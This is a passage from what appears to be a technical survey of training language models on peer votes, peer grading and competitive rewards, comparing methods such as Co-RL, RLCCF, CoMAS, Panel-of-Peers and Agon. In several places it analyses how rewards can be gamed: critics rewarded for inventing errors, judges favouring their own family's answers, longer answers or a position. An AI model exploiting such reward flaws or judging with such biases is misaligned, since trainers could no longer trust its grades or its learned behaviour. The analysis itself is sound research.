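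One possible reason is that when all 12 responses are wrong, the model learns nothing from rewards based on the true answer, whereas a majority vote usually still rewards some of the responses. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, found that including such problems made the update from majority votes larger without changing its direction much. In a short run, this could have the same effect as a higher learning rate.

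TTRL was also less stable. Its accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B collapsed late in training, and by the end of the run Co-RL was about 22 points ahead on MATH-500. The gap on that test is only 2 points in the benchmark results, so TTRL's score there probably comes from before the collapse. Someone without labelled problems would have trouble knowing when to stop training, so stability matters more than the average scores suggest.

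A second view of a problem can also come from a single model. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took the answer key from the same model's answers to a reworded question, or from a slowly updated copy of the model. Co-RL used training settings from this work and scored 1.1 to 3.7 points higher than the slow-copy version.

Zhang and colleagues' results also show why gains over an untrained model can mislead. Before training, Qwen3-8B-Base scored 72.4% on MATH-500 but only 27.8% on GSM8K, whose school problems are much easier. It probably lost most of its GSM8K points by giving answers in the wrong format. Training on votes from reworded questions raised the GSM8K score to 93.7%, but much of that rise may have come from learning the expected format.

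#### The budget-matched test

Co-RL trains two models, so it takes twice as much compute as one TTRL run. To make the comparison fair, Yang and colleagues also trained both models in each pair with TTRL, and took a vote over eight responses from each model at test time. They also tested each pair as an ensemble, with four responses from each model. The scores are averages over GSM8K, MATH-500 and AMC.

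| | TTRL | Co-RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.6 | 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 49.8 | 59.9 |
| The two together | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 60.5 | 63.6 |
| The two together | 69.7 | 72.3 |

Co-RL leads in every row, but by only 0.3 points for Qwen2.5-3B, which did worse than its TTRL counterpart on two of the three benchmarks. The ten-point lead for the smaller Llama model is hard to trust. It comes mostly from GSM8K, where TTRL scored 65.7% with eight votes. The same model and method scored 77.9% with single answers in the main results, and voting normally raises a score, so something may have gone wrong with the eight-vote baseline. The ensembles give better evidence, with leads of 2.0 and 2.6 points that can't be due to an extra model.

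#### Three-model rings and image models

Yang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct in three-model rings, with a different third model each time. The third model's average rose from 39.1% to 47.3% for Qwen3-1.7B, from 48.7% to 52.6% for Phi-4-mini-Instruct, and from 36.6% to 40.3% for Granite-3.3-2B-Instruct. All three scored at least as high as they did when trained with true answers, though Qwen3-1.7B only tied with TTRL.

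It isn't clear that a third model helps the first two. In the ring with Qwen3-1.7B, Llama reached 44.7%, 0.8 points higher than in the Co-RL+ pair, while Qwen2.5-3B reached 48.5%, 0.8 points lower. Each model in a ring is still rewarded for agreeing with only one peer, so a larger group doesn't make any single answer key more reliable.

Co-RL also improved models that answer questions about images. Yang and colleagues tested four such models with each of two training sets. Co-RL raised scores in all eight cases, by 1.6 to 4.4 points, and beat TTRL in six. On one training set, TTRL lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 51.9% to 48.0%, while Co-RL raised it to 54.4%. In a separate comparison on text, Co-RL averaged 63.0%, against 58.9% for CoMAS, in which a peer acts as judge.

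### Why wrong keys do limited damage

Wilson and colleagues offer an explanation for why votes that are often wrong can train a model nearly as well as true answers. A GRPO update combines the gradients from a whole batch of problems. With batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the rest came from the other problems. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, 76 problems had some correct responses but a wrong majority answer. The update from the votes still made correct responses more likely on 82% of them.

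This works if the mistakes are unrelated to one another. The gradients from correct keys partly point in the same direction and add up, while those from unrelated mistakes point in different directions and mostly cancel. To test this, Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the true rewards and measured the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Flipping rewards at random left the cosine at about 1. When they instead penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest incorrect ones, it fell to 0.29.

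In a cohort, a peer's accuracy matters less than whether its errors are systematic. Scattered mistakes mostly add noise, but a peer that always rounds to two decimal places, for example, would push the other model in the same direction across many problems.

In Wilson and colleagues' runs, training on true answers still worked better than training on votes, but most of the advantage didn't show up in single-answer tests. On MATH-500, training on votes raised single-answer accuracy by 23.7 points, and training on true answers raised it by 26.2. When the model answered 64 times and its most common answer was scored, the gains were 2.6 and 9.9 points. Training on votes had mostly taught the model to give its preferred answer more reliably. Co-RL's main benchmark results come from single responses, so they may understate what true answers would add.

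Qwen models are also a poor test of whether a reward is informative because, as Wilson and colleagues note, they improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. This could have inflated the gains of the two Qwen models in the Co-RL+ pairs, which were 7.2 and 7.9 points, compared with 5.2 and 3.0 for the Llama models. It is less likely to explain the leads over TTRL, since both methods would benefit.

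### Weaker models as teachers

When Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B trained together, the larger model ended at 57.4%, compared with 54.9% after training on its own votes. This is weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model provides the training signal for a stronger one. Earlier work generally used a fixed teacher. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) illustrates the puzzle with a student that is right 60% of the time, learns from a teacher that is right 70% of the time, and ends up at 75%. The paper explores the explanation that the teacher and student know different things.

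With votes, this could happen because a model that is weaker on average can still be stronger on a particular problem, as Llama was on the asymptote question. The weaker model's key is useful on such a problem, and when its key is wrong, it has no effect if the stronger model never makes the same mistake.

Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as its peer than with Qwen2.5-3B, reaching 58.2%, even though Llama had scored lower than Qwen2.5-3B before training on MATH-500, the test closest to the training problems (49.6% against 55.8%). Yang and colleagues attribute the result to Llama's mistakes overlapping less with those of Qwen2.5-7B. But the difference between the two peers is only 0.8 points, and Llama had the higher average over all seven benchmarks.

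A teacher that is learning may also help for reasons other than its accuracy. Wilson and colleagues graded a partly trained model's responses against votes from the frozen starting model. These votes were right on 33% of the problems, and the partly trained model's own votes were right on 35%. Yet the frozen model's votes produced only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for the partly trained model's own votes. The frozen model was an earlier version of the student, but if the same holds for a separate peer, it would help explain why Qwen2.5-7B learned less from a frozen 3B teacher than from one that was also learning.

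A model can still learn well from frozen peers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had a model answer 6,000 GSM8K problems eight times each, kept up to two responses per problem that matched an answer key, and fine-tuned the model on them. The key was the model's own vote, the consensus of three frozen models from other families, or the true answers. The table gives the change in percentage points.

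| Source of the key | 1.5B model, MATH-500 | 1.5B model, GSM8K | 7B model, MATH-500 | 7B model, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own vote | +1.5 | −2.3 | +9.0 | +3.7 |
| Three frozen peers | +4.5 | −1.3 | +8.5 | +5.7 |
| True answers | +5.5 | +0.3 | +10.5 | +1.7 |

On MATH-500, training the 1.5B model on the peers' key gave most of the benefit of training on true answers. But two of the three peers were 7B models, so the small model had much stronger teachers. The 7B model did no better on MATH-500 with the peers' key than with its own. Liu ran each version only once, so small differences mean little. Still, the pattern suggests that peers help less once a model's own votes are good.

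### RLCCF's results

Yuan and colleagues trained four models from different developers on 700 unlabelled problems, 100 from each of the seven subjects in MATH. Each model wrote 16 responses to a problem, which gave 64 votes per problem. The TTRL runs also used 64 votes per problem, but all from one model, and kept 16 responses for the update. Because the RLCCF models shared their votes, together they generated a quarter as many responses as four separate TTRL runs would.

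Yuan and colleagues report an average gain of 16.72% relative to the starting scores. In absolute terms, the average gain is 5.3 percentage points. The table gives averages over MATH-500, AMC, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | RLCCF | RLCCF's gain in points | RLCCF's relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.92 | 40.31 | 40.60 | 8.68 | 27.2% |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.99 | 36.96 | 38.48 | 5.49 | 16.6% |
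| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.51 | 39.65 | 39.80 | 5.29 | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.68 | 24.00 | 25.51 | 1.83 | 7.7% |
| Majority vote of all four | 48.70 | 48.06 | 50.90 | 2.20 | 4.5% |

RLCCF beat TTRL by about 1.5 points on GLM and Llama, but by only 0.29 on Qwen and 0.15 on InternLM. Differences that small could easily come from chance. As in Co-RL, a Qwen model gained the most from training and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained the least.

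Four models trained separately with TTRL each improved individually, but their combined vote was slightly less accurate than that of the four untrained models. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which TTRL made each model more consistent, but on different answers, and the group's vote was wrong. After training with a shared key, the group's vote improved by 2.2 points, with nearly all of the gain on AMC and OlympiadBench.

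Another experiment paired a Qwen model specialised in mathematics with one specialised in code and trained them on 100 maths problems and 100 coding problems. The pair outperformed either specialist trained alone on the mixture. This setup is close to the best case for a shared vote because one model is likely to know more than the other about each kind of problem.

### When the most consistent model is wrong

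RLCCF's weights are based on the assumption that a model is more likely to be right when it keeps giving the same answer. On MATH-500, Yuan and colleagues found correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 between self-consistency and accuracy, each calculated for a single model. But the weights depend on comparisons between models, and these correlations don't show, for example, that a very consistent GLM is more reliable than a less consistent Qwen.

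Suppose model A gives the same wrong answer 16 times out of 16. Models B and C are each right 10 times out of 16, and their other answers are scattered.

| | Votes | Self-consistency | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, for the wrong answer | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| B, for the right answer | 10 | 0.625 | 6.25 |
| C, for the right answer | 10 | 0.625 | 6.25 |

The right answer wins 20 votes to 16 without weights but loses 12.5 to 16 with them. Consistency counts twice in the weighted vote, because a consistent model casts more votes for its most common answer and each of those votes has a higher weight. Two equally consistent models can outvote a unanimous A only if each gives the right answer at least 12 times out of 16, compared with nine times without weights.

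With the right key, the correct responses from B and C would each have an advantage of +0.77, and their other responses −1.29. A would learn nothing, because it never gave the right answer. With the wrong key, A's rewards are all 1, B's and C's are all 0, and none of the three models changes. The only harm from the weights in this case is that B and C miss a useful update. But if B had given A's answer once, that response would have an advantage of +3.87, and B's ten correct responses would all become less likely.

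The same arithmetic helps when the consistent model is right and the other two share a mistake. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the weights helped on balance, improving the four models by 0.26 to 1.04 points and the group's vote by 1.29 points. Without the weights, RLCCF scored 39.74 on Qwen and 39.54 on InternLM, both slightly below TTRL.

The weights may become less informative as training goes on, because training makes models more consistent whether or not they are right. In one of Wilson and colleagues' runs, the most common answer's share of responses rose from 38% to 55% over 26 steps, while the proportion of problems on which that answer was correct rose only from 34% to 37%. This happened even though the run used true answers as the key.

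More responses from the same models wouldn't fix the example either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two sources of error in a vote: a small sample of responses may happen to favour an answer that the model doesn't usually give, or the model's usual answer may be wrong. A larger sample reduces only the first kind of error.

Another option is to judge each model by its record over many problems. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) estimate each model's reliability from patterns of agreement, without labels. They use expectation maximisation, which alternates between estimating the right answers from the current reliability estimates and updating those estimates according to how well each model matches the answers. If B and C usually agreed with each other and A usually disagreed with both, A's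 votes would come to count for less, however consistent A was. With nine models of up to 3B parameters and 1,560 questions, this worked about as well as weights fitted with true labels. Rozza and colleagues used the method to combine answers, not to train models. If B and C kept making the same mistakes, the method would still rate them as reliable.

*Self-Harmony* (2025) combines votes using the harmonic mean instead of a simple sum. It was designed for one model that answers both an original question and a reworded version, but the arithmetic applies equally well to two models. Suppose one model gives a wrong answer 75% of the time and the right one 25%, while the other gives a different wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 45%. With a simple sum, the first wrong answer beats the right one by 0.75 to 0.70. The harmonic mean is zero for any answer that one model never gives, so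 the right answer wins with 0.32. This wouldn't help in the earlier example, because A never gives the right answer.

### Which tasks allow voting

Voting works only when a program can compare the answers, as it can with numbers, short formulas and multiple-choice letters. Two essays or two pieces of medical advice almost never match word for word, so every response would count as a different answer. Voting also compares only final answers, so a response with faulty reasoning gets the full reward if its answer happens to match the majority.

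Even short answers can be hard to match. Liu looked at six science questions on which four models had all apparently given the same wrong answer, and found that two of the answers were correct but written differently from the answer key. In one, the models had answered "1, 2, and 4" and the answer key had "1, 2, 4". If two peers in training wrote the same answer in different styles and the program failed to match them, correct responses would lose their reward. This would happen in the same way on many problems, so the errors wouldn't cancel out across a batch.

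Questions with few possible answers are also a problem, because wrong answers are more likely to match by chance. On a yes-or-no question, any two models that are wrong give the same answer. In Liu's tests, all four models agreed on a wrong answer for 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, but for 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions, which have ten options each.

Programs are too long to compare as text, but researchers can compare what they do. For each of 164 coding problems, Liu ran the models' programs on the same set of about 25 inputs and counted two programs as agreeing if all their outputs matched. The chosen program passed the final tests 95.2% of the time when all four models agreed and 52.9% of the time when they disagreed. Liu didn't use agreement as a training reward. Measuring agreement also requires suitable inputs, which often come from the same people who write the tests.

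Training on votes on mathematics answers can also improve skills that voting can't measure directly, but not reliably. Co-RL+ raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on HumanEval, where models write short programs, from 56.1% to 62.8%, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell from 65.2% to 64.6%.

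## Scores from peers acting as judges

A peer can grade answers that are too long or too varied for voting. Two methods, CoMAS for text and Panel-of-Peers for questions about images, train models on these grades without a task signal.

### How CoMAS divides the reward

Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CoMAS*, turned a discussion between models into rewards. Each round has three steps:

1. One model writes a solution, after reading up to two earlier rounds of discussion.
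2. A model acting as critic lists every error it can find in the solution.
3. A model acting as scorer reads the solution and the critique and gives a score from 1 to 3.

If τ is the score, the rewards are

solver's reward = (τ − 1) / 2

critic's reward = 1 − solver's reward = (3 − τ) / 2

| Score | Meaning | Solver's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The solution is correct and the critic's objections are wrong | 1 | 0 |
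| 2 | The critic found minor flaws, but the solution is still mostly correct | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | The critic found a fatal mistake | 0 | 1 |

The two rewards always add up to 1, so the critic gains whatever the solver loses. This gives the solver a reason to be right and the critic a reason to find real mistakes. When Xue and colleagues removed either the critic or the scorer, the rewards went wrong and the models ended up worse than before training. But a critic that truthfully reports no errors in a correct solution earns nothing. It can't earn less by inventing an error, and it earns more if the scorer believes the objection.

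The scorer receives a reward of 0 for any score that a program can read and −1 for a badly formatted response. Xue and colleagues chose this to keep the scorer neutral. If high scores brought more reward, for example, models would learn to give them. The scorer also gets no reward for accuracy, because there is no answer key for checking its scores. A model's scoring can therefore improve only as a by-product of what it learns as a solver and critic.

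One of Xue and colleagues' sample discussions shows what this can lead to. The task is to find the length of a copper wire that weighs 22 g and is 0.25 mm thick, and the correct answer is about 5,000 cm.

| Solver's answer | Score | Solver's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.14 cm | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5,000 cm | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4,840 cm | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first critic noticed that the solver had made the radius ten times too large, though it also listed errors that weren't there. The second critic raised muddled objections to a correct solution and still earned half the reward. The third solver miscalculated the wire's cross-section, which made its answer about 3% too low. Its critic gave the right cross-section but concluded that the wire was 2.38 cm long, and the scorer rejected the whole critique. As a result, the third solver's slightly wrong answer earned twice as much as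 the second solver's correct one.

### When a model scores its own work

CoMAS picks the model for each step at random from the whole cohort, so a model can score its own solution. With four models, this happens a quarter of the time, and the scorer wrote neither the solution nor the critique in only 9 of 16 cases (¾ × ¾). With two models, the scorer wrote neither in 1 of 4 cases.

The update doesn't directly teach a model to favour its own solutions, because every readable score earns the same reward. The scoring prompt also doesn't identify who wrote the solution. The larger problem is that a model may well overlook its own mistakes when scoring. In the main experiment, using a different model as the scorer didn't reduce this risk at first, because all four models started as copies of the same one.

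### How accurate the peers' rewards were

Xue and colleagues trained four copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 2,000 tasks (600 in mathematics, 600 in coding and 800 in science), without the answers. The copies discussed each task for eight rounds, and each learned only from its own responses. GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, but in a discussion nearly every prompt is different. Xue and colleagues therefore used REINFORCE++, which compares each reward with the average for the batch. They set the weight of the KL penalty to zero, so the models were not penalized for moving away from their starting point.

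Xue and colleagues also checked the rewards against a verifier that they didn't use for training. Of the solutions rewarded as correct, 39.5% were actually correct at the start and 50.1% were after 30 steps. They took this as evidence that the models improved because the rewards became more accurate.

But the models' own accuracy on validation problems also rose, from 38.4% to 45.8%. If the scored solutions were correct at about the same rate, marking solutions as correct at random would have given nearly the same results, and the peers' judgment would have added only about 1 point at the start and 4 at the end. The rewards also identified only 29% of the correct solutions at the end, down from a peak of 38% at step 10. As with wrong votes, a signal this weak can still train a model if the errors are unrelated.

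### CoMAS's results

Xue and colleagues tested the models on seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge. The models answered in four ways: with a single response, by majority vote over several responses from one model, through debate, and through AutoGen, a framework in which models solve a problem by conversing. The table gives the average percentage over all the benchmarks. MAPoRL trains models in debates, here with rewards from a verifier.

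| Way of answering | Untrained | TTRL | MAPoRL | CoMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | 54.2 | 55.0 | 55.2 | 55.7 |
| Majority vote | 56.9 | 58.2 | 58.2 | 58.9 |
| Debate | 56.5 | 57.7 | 57.9 | 58.3 |
| AutoGen | 33.5 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 43.3 |

With single responses, CoMAS raised the average score by 1.5 points, with gains of 0.7 to 2.2 on individual benchmarks. When Xue and colleagues repeated these tests with five random seeds, the average gain was 2.0 points. They didn't repeat the training, so another training run might give a different result. CoMAS did slightly better than MAPoRL, even though MAPoRL had a verifier. The comparison with TTRL is less fair, because voting doesn't work on the coding and science tasks and TTRL received dummy rewards for them.

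The largest gain, 19.8 points, came in AutoGen, where training raised the score on GSM8K from 52.6% to 72.4%. But the untrained model scored 84.0% on the same problems when it answered alone, so using AutoGen had lowered its score by 31.4 points, and training recovered only 19.8 of them. Even after training, the models did worse in AutoGen than a single untrained model on all seven benchmarks.

Two other results suggest that most of this gain does not come from learning from peers. A single model that played all three roles during training gained even more on GSM8K in AutoGen (20.8 points). When Xue and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already scored 87.4% on GSM8K in AutoGen before training, the gain was only 2.6 points. The 7B model's average gain over the seven benchmarks was about 1.5 points both in AutoGen and with single responses.

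#### More models or different models

Xue and colleagues also varied the cohort size and paired Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, from the untrained Qwen model.

| Way of answering | One Qwen | Two Qwens | Four Qwens | Qwen and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single response | +0.1 | +0.3 | +1.5 | +2.2 |
| Majority vote | −0.2 | +0.9 | +2.0 | +2.8 |
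| Debate | −0.2 | +1.2 | +1.8 | +2.1 |
| AutoGen | +7.9 | +9.7 | +9.8 | +6.6 |

Outside AutoGen, a single model learned almost nothing from judging itself, and larger cohorts did better. Some of that improvement may come from extra training data, because larger cohorts also generated more of it. The run with four models generated 25.2 billion tokens and the run with one model generated 1.6 billion, a difference of about four times per model.

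The mixed pair is better evidence that peers matter. With half as many models, it did better than four copies of Qwen in every setup except AutoGen. A scorer from another family is more likely to notice a mistake that the solver's own family tends to make. It isn't clear why the mixed pair did worse in AutoGen.

### Panel-of-Peers

*Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (Hernandez, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied peer grading to models that answer questions about images. The three models on the panel were built on the language models Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. All three used the same kind of image encoder and had learned from the same image data.

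Each member writes 15 answers to a question, and all three members grade all 45 answers, including their own. Each judge gives an answer 1 to 5 points on each of five criteria: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A program divides each judge's total by 25 and averages the three results. The highest-scoring answer becomes the preferred answer if its average is at least 0.85, and the lowest-scoring answer becomes the rejected answer.

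Every member then trains on these pairs with SimPO, an algorithm that makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, so an answer doesn't gain or lose just because it is longer. The updated members write and grade the answers for the next round. Hernandez and colleagues ran three rounds, each with about 300,000 pairs.

The grading prompt defines a verbosity of 1 as very concise and 5 as highly detailed, and a complexity of 1 as understandable by children and 5 as expert level. Longer and more technical answers therefore get more points even from a judge that follows the instructions perfectly. For example, if the question is where a car is parked, a detailed description with some mistakes would get more points for verbosity than the correct answer "spot 31".

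| Criterion | Short, correct answer | Long answer with mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5 | 4 |
| Correctness | 5 | 3 |
| Coherence | 5 | 5 |
| Complexity | 1 | 5 |
| Verbosity | 1 | 5 |
| Grade | 17/25 = 0.68 | 22/25 = 0.88 |

Only the long answer passes the threshold. If the short answer had the lowest grade of the 45, it would become the rejected answer.

#### Results on fifteen benchmarks

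Over three rounds, the members' average scores on fifteen benchmarks rose from about 48% to about 57%:

| Member | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 47.7 | 54.3 | 55.7 | 56.4 |
| Vicuna | 48.0 | 53.1 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3 | 48.7 | 55.6 | 57.3 | 58.2 |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The gains varied across benchmarks. Mistral's score on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, rose from 58.0% to 86.9%, while its score on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image, rose only from 87.0% to 87.7%.

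The training data included questions, but not answers, from the training sets of four of the benchmarks, including ScienceQA. The members gained about 15 points on average on these four and about 8 on the other eleven. Practice on similar questions probably explains only part of the overall gain.

Sampling many answers also helped. When each member wrote only one answer per question, the averages after three rounds were 51.2% to 53.7%. With 45 answers to choose from, the best and worst are further apart, and the best is more likely to be good.

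Hernandez and colleagues also fine-tuned the Vicuna model on the true answers to 900,000 questions, and it averaged 54.0%, about 3 points less than with peer grading. The true answers were often short and noisy, and the model only learned to imitate them, whereas with peer grading it learned from comparisons between good and bad answers that the panel had written. The difference in scores therefore doesn't show that the peers' grades were more accurate than the true answers.

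### Who pays for a bad judgment

In CoMAS, an inaccurate score moves reward from the solver to the critic or the other way round. In the wire example, the solver with the correct answer lost half its reward to a critic that had found nothing wrong. Only the models that wrote the solution and the critique learn from the inaccurate score.

Panel-of-Peers gives each judge less influence over the grade, but one judge's mistake can affect the training of more models. If one judge gives a wrong answer 5 points for correctness instead of 1, the average grade rises by 4/75, or about 0.05, which could lift the answer from 0.80 to the threshold of 0.85. All three members would then train on the resulting pair, including any that had graded the answer correctly.

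Neither method penalizes an individual judge for its own bad judgments. Averaging helps when judges make unrelated mistakes, but it can't remove a bias they share. Repeating a judgment doesn't help with bias either. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 language models as judges and found two, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that gave nearly the same verdicts every time but strongly favoured answers in a particular position.

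### Biases of language models as judges

#### Favouring their own family

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families compare one another's answers to 194 prompts, producing 9,312 judgments. A judge may often prefer its own family's answers simply because they are good, so the researchers compared how the same family's answers did with different judges. Gemma's answers, for instance, got 54.3% support from the Gemma judge and 45.9% from the others.

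All four families favoured their own answers, Llama by 3.4 percentage points, Qwen and Yi by 7.6, and Gemma by 8.4. The effect remained when Awuni and colleagues controlled for quality using human ratings. Familiarity is a likely reason, because judges gave each token in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens in other families' answers. Accounting for this shrank the effect by 61%, though this correlation doesn't prove that familiarity causes the bias.

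In Panel-of-Peers, three judges grade each answer, one built on the same language model as the answer's writer and two built on others. If all three judges favored answers from their own language model equally, this bias would raise all the grades by about the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged, but Awuni and colleagues' results suggest that its strength may differ between judges. All three judges might also prefer answers written in a familiar style common to most language models, which could affect the ranking too.

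#### Favouring their own answers

Hernandez and colleagues found that excluding self-grades made little difference, and suggested this was because judges don't know who wrote an answer. But they had the panel choose answers without training on the choices, so their test wouldn't have shown small effects that build up over several rounds.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for hiding the author from the judge. Judges that didn't know the source showed no preference for their own selections. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. But Chae and colleagues chose a task in which writing style couldn't influence the judges. In CoMAS and Panel-of-Peers, a judge reads the full text, so it may still favour a familiar style even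 without knowing the author.

Some apparent self-preference is ordinary error. A model that can't solve a problem may accept its own wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the difference as self-preference. Both kinds of mistake harm training, though, because they reward wrong answers.

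#### Favouring length and detail

Measurements of length bias are inconsistent. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between answer length and the judge's verdict (below 0.011 for all 21 models). But they used only one set of instructions, and the longer answers in their data may also have differed in quality from the shorter ones.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by padding answers without improving them. Three judges preferred the padded versions, with bias scores of +0.24 to +0.44, while a Claude model slightly preferred the originals (−0.12). Length bias seems to depend a lot on the judge and the test. In Panel-of-Peers, even a judge without this bias would reward length, because the prompt includes an instruction to give extra points for verbosity.

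Vision-language models have a related weakness when they judge answers about images. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that they tend to choose the more informative answer even when it is wrong. On a benchmark where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, judges were right more than 65% of the time. When the researchers raised that share to 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always chose the more informative answer would score 68% on the first version and 50% on the second.

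This bias could teach a panel to add plausible details that aren't in the image. Hernandez and colleagues' results don't show that happening, since all three members improved on both benchmarks for this kind of error. But most of their fifteen benchmarks use multiple-choice questions or short answers, which don't measure whether the models' longer descriptions became less accurate.

#### Favouring a position

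When two answers appear side by side, their order influences many judges. Awuni and colleagues found that swapping the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for Gemma. If a judge had a stable preference and only made random mistakes, swapping would change the winner at most half the time. CoMAS and Panel-of-Peers avoid the problem by grading one answer at a time. Hernandez and colleagues also tried showing judges all the answers together, which was faster but gave worse results, partly because 45 answers made the prompt too long.

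## Rewards for beating or challenging a learning rival

In competitive training, a model earns more for doing what a rival model couldn't, so the rival affects its reward without voting on its answers or grading them. CoMAS is partly competitive because the critic gains whatever the solver loses, but a third model judges who wins. Debate and prover-verifier training also use opposed rewards, mainly to make models' claims easier to check. Agon, a method from July 2026, uses an answer key to decide who wins.

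### How Agon works

Agon trains two models on problems with known answers. In its experiments, the models are two adapters (small sets of trainable weights) attached to the same frozen language model, so they learn separately but share most of their weights. One training step goes as follows:

1. One model, the drafter, writes eight solutions to a problem and ends each with a summary.
2. The other model, the solver, attempts the problem eight times. Before each attempt, it reads the summary of a different draft, without the drafter's full reasoning or final answer.
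3. An answer key marks all 16 answers.
4. Each model runs a GRPO update, with advantages calculated separately for the eight drafts and the eight attempts.
5. The models swap roles for the next step.

In a made-up example from Agon, the drafter drops a minus sign while integrating x√(1 − x²) from 0 to 1 and gets a negative area. The solver reads the summary, finds the lost sign and answers 1/3.

Let c(a) be 1 if the draft is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let c(b) be the same for the solver's answer. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the solver's reward is

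R = 2c(b) + c(b)(1 − c(a))

The second term is the bonus, which the solver earns only when it is right and the draft is wrong.

| Draft | Solver's answer | Drafter's reward | Solver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The drafter's reward doesn't depend on the solver, so it gains nothing by writing a misleading summary to keep the solver from beating it. Only the solver competes in each step, but the models swap roles, so both get practice at drafting and competing. Accuracy on the developers' main test was 61% with swapping and 52% with fixed roles.

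### Why subtracting the rival's score does nothing

A more obvious way to reward competition would be to subtract the rival's score from the model's own. Agon's developers show that this adds no expected learning signal. The draft is finished before the solver starts writing, so nothing the solver does can change c(a). Subtracting c(a) lowers the reward of every response the solver might have written by the same amount. If π(b) is the probability of response b, the average effect on the solver's weights is proportional to

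c(a) × Σ π(b) ∇log π(b) = c(a) × ∇Σ π(b) = c(a) × ∇1 = 0

where the sum runs over all possible responses and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the solver's weights. The probabilities always add up to 1, so training can't lower them all at once.

The developers tested this margin as 2c(b) + c(b) − c(a), which simplifies to 3c(b) − c(a). Raising the coefficient of c(b) from 2 to 3 doesn't help either, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. The table shows a group of four attempts, each made after reading a different draft, with advantages in brackets.

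| Draft | Solver's answer | No competition, 2c(b) | Margin, 3c(b) − c(a) | Agon's bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 2 (+1.00) | 3 (+1.26) | 3 (+1.35) |
| Right | Right | 2 (+1.00) | 2 (+0.63) | 2 (+0.58) |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 (−1.00) | 0 (−0.63) | 0 (−0.96) |
| Right | Wrong | 0 (−1.00) | −1 (−1.26) | 0 (−0.96) |

The margin adds the same 0.63 to the advantage of every attempt that followed a wrong draft, whether or not the attempt succeeded, so the gap in advantage between a right and a wrong answer is 1.90 after either kind of draft. With Agon's bonus, the gap is 2.31 after a wrong draft and 1.54 after a right one, so the solver learns more from the cases where the rival failed.

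The bonus also has no effect if the program compares all four attempts with the same draft. Two right answers and two wrong ones earn rewards of 3, 3, 0 and 0 if that draft is wrong, and 2, 2, 0 and 0 if it is right. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 in both cases, because normalisation cancels any change that multiplies every reward in a group by the same positive number or adds the same number to each.

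The experimental results agree with the algebra. Accuracy was 46% without competition, 49% with the margin and 61% with the bonus. The difference between 46% and 49% could easily be due to chance. When the developers compared all of a model's attempts with one hidden draft, accuracy was 32%, close to the 30% from ordinary GRPO.

The same algebra applies to the method in *Interactive Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which adds a term to each response's reward. The term is the reward minus the peer's average on the same question, divided by the range of the peer's rewards. Suppose three responses have rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the peer's average is 0.5 with a range of 0.8. The new rewards are 1.4, 0.725 and 0.05. They are still evenly spaced, so the advantages stay at +1.22, 0 and −1.22. With two models, Lin and colleagues limit the term to between −1 and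 1, and any benefit from the term has to come from that limit.

### Agon's results

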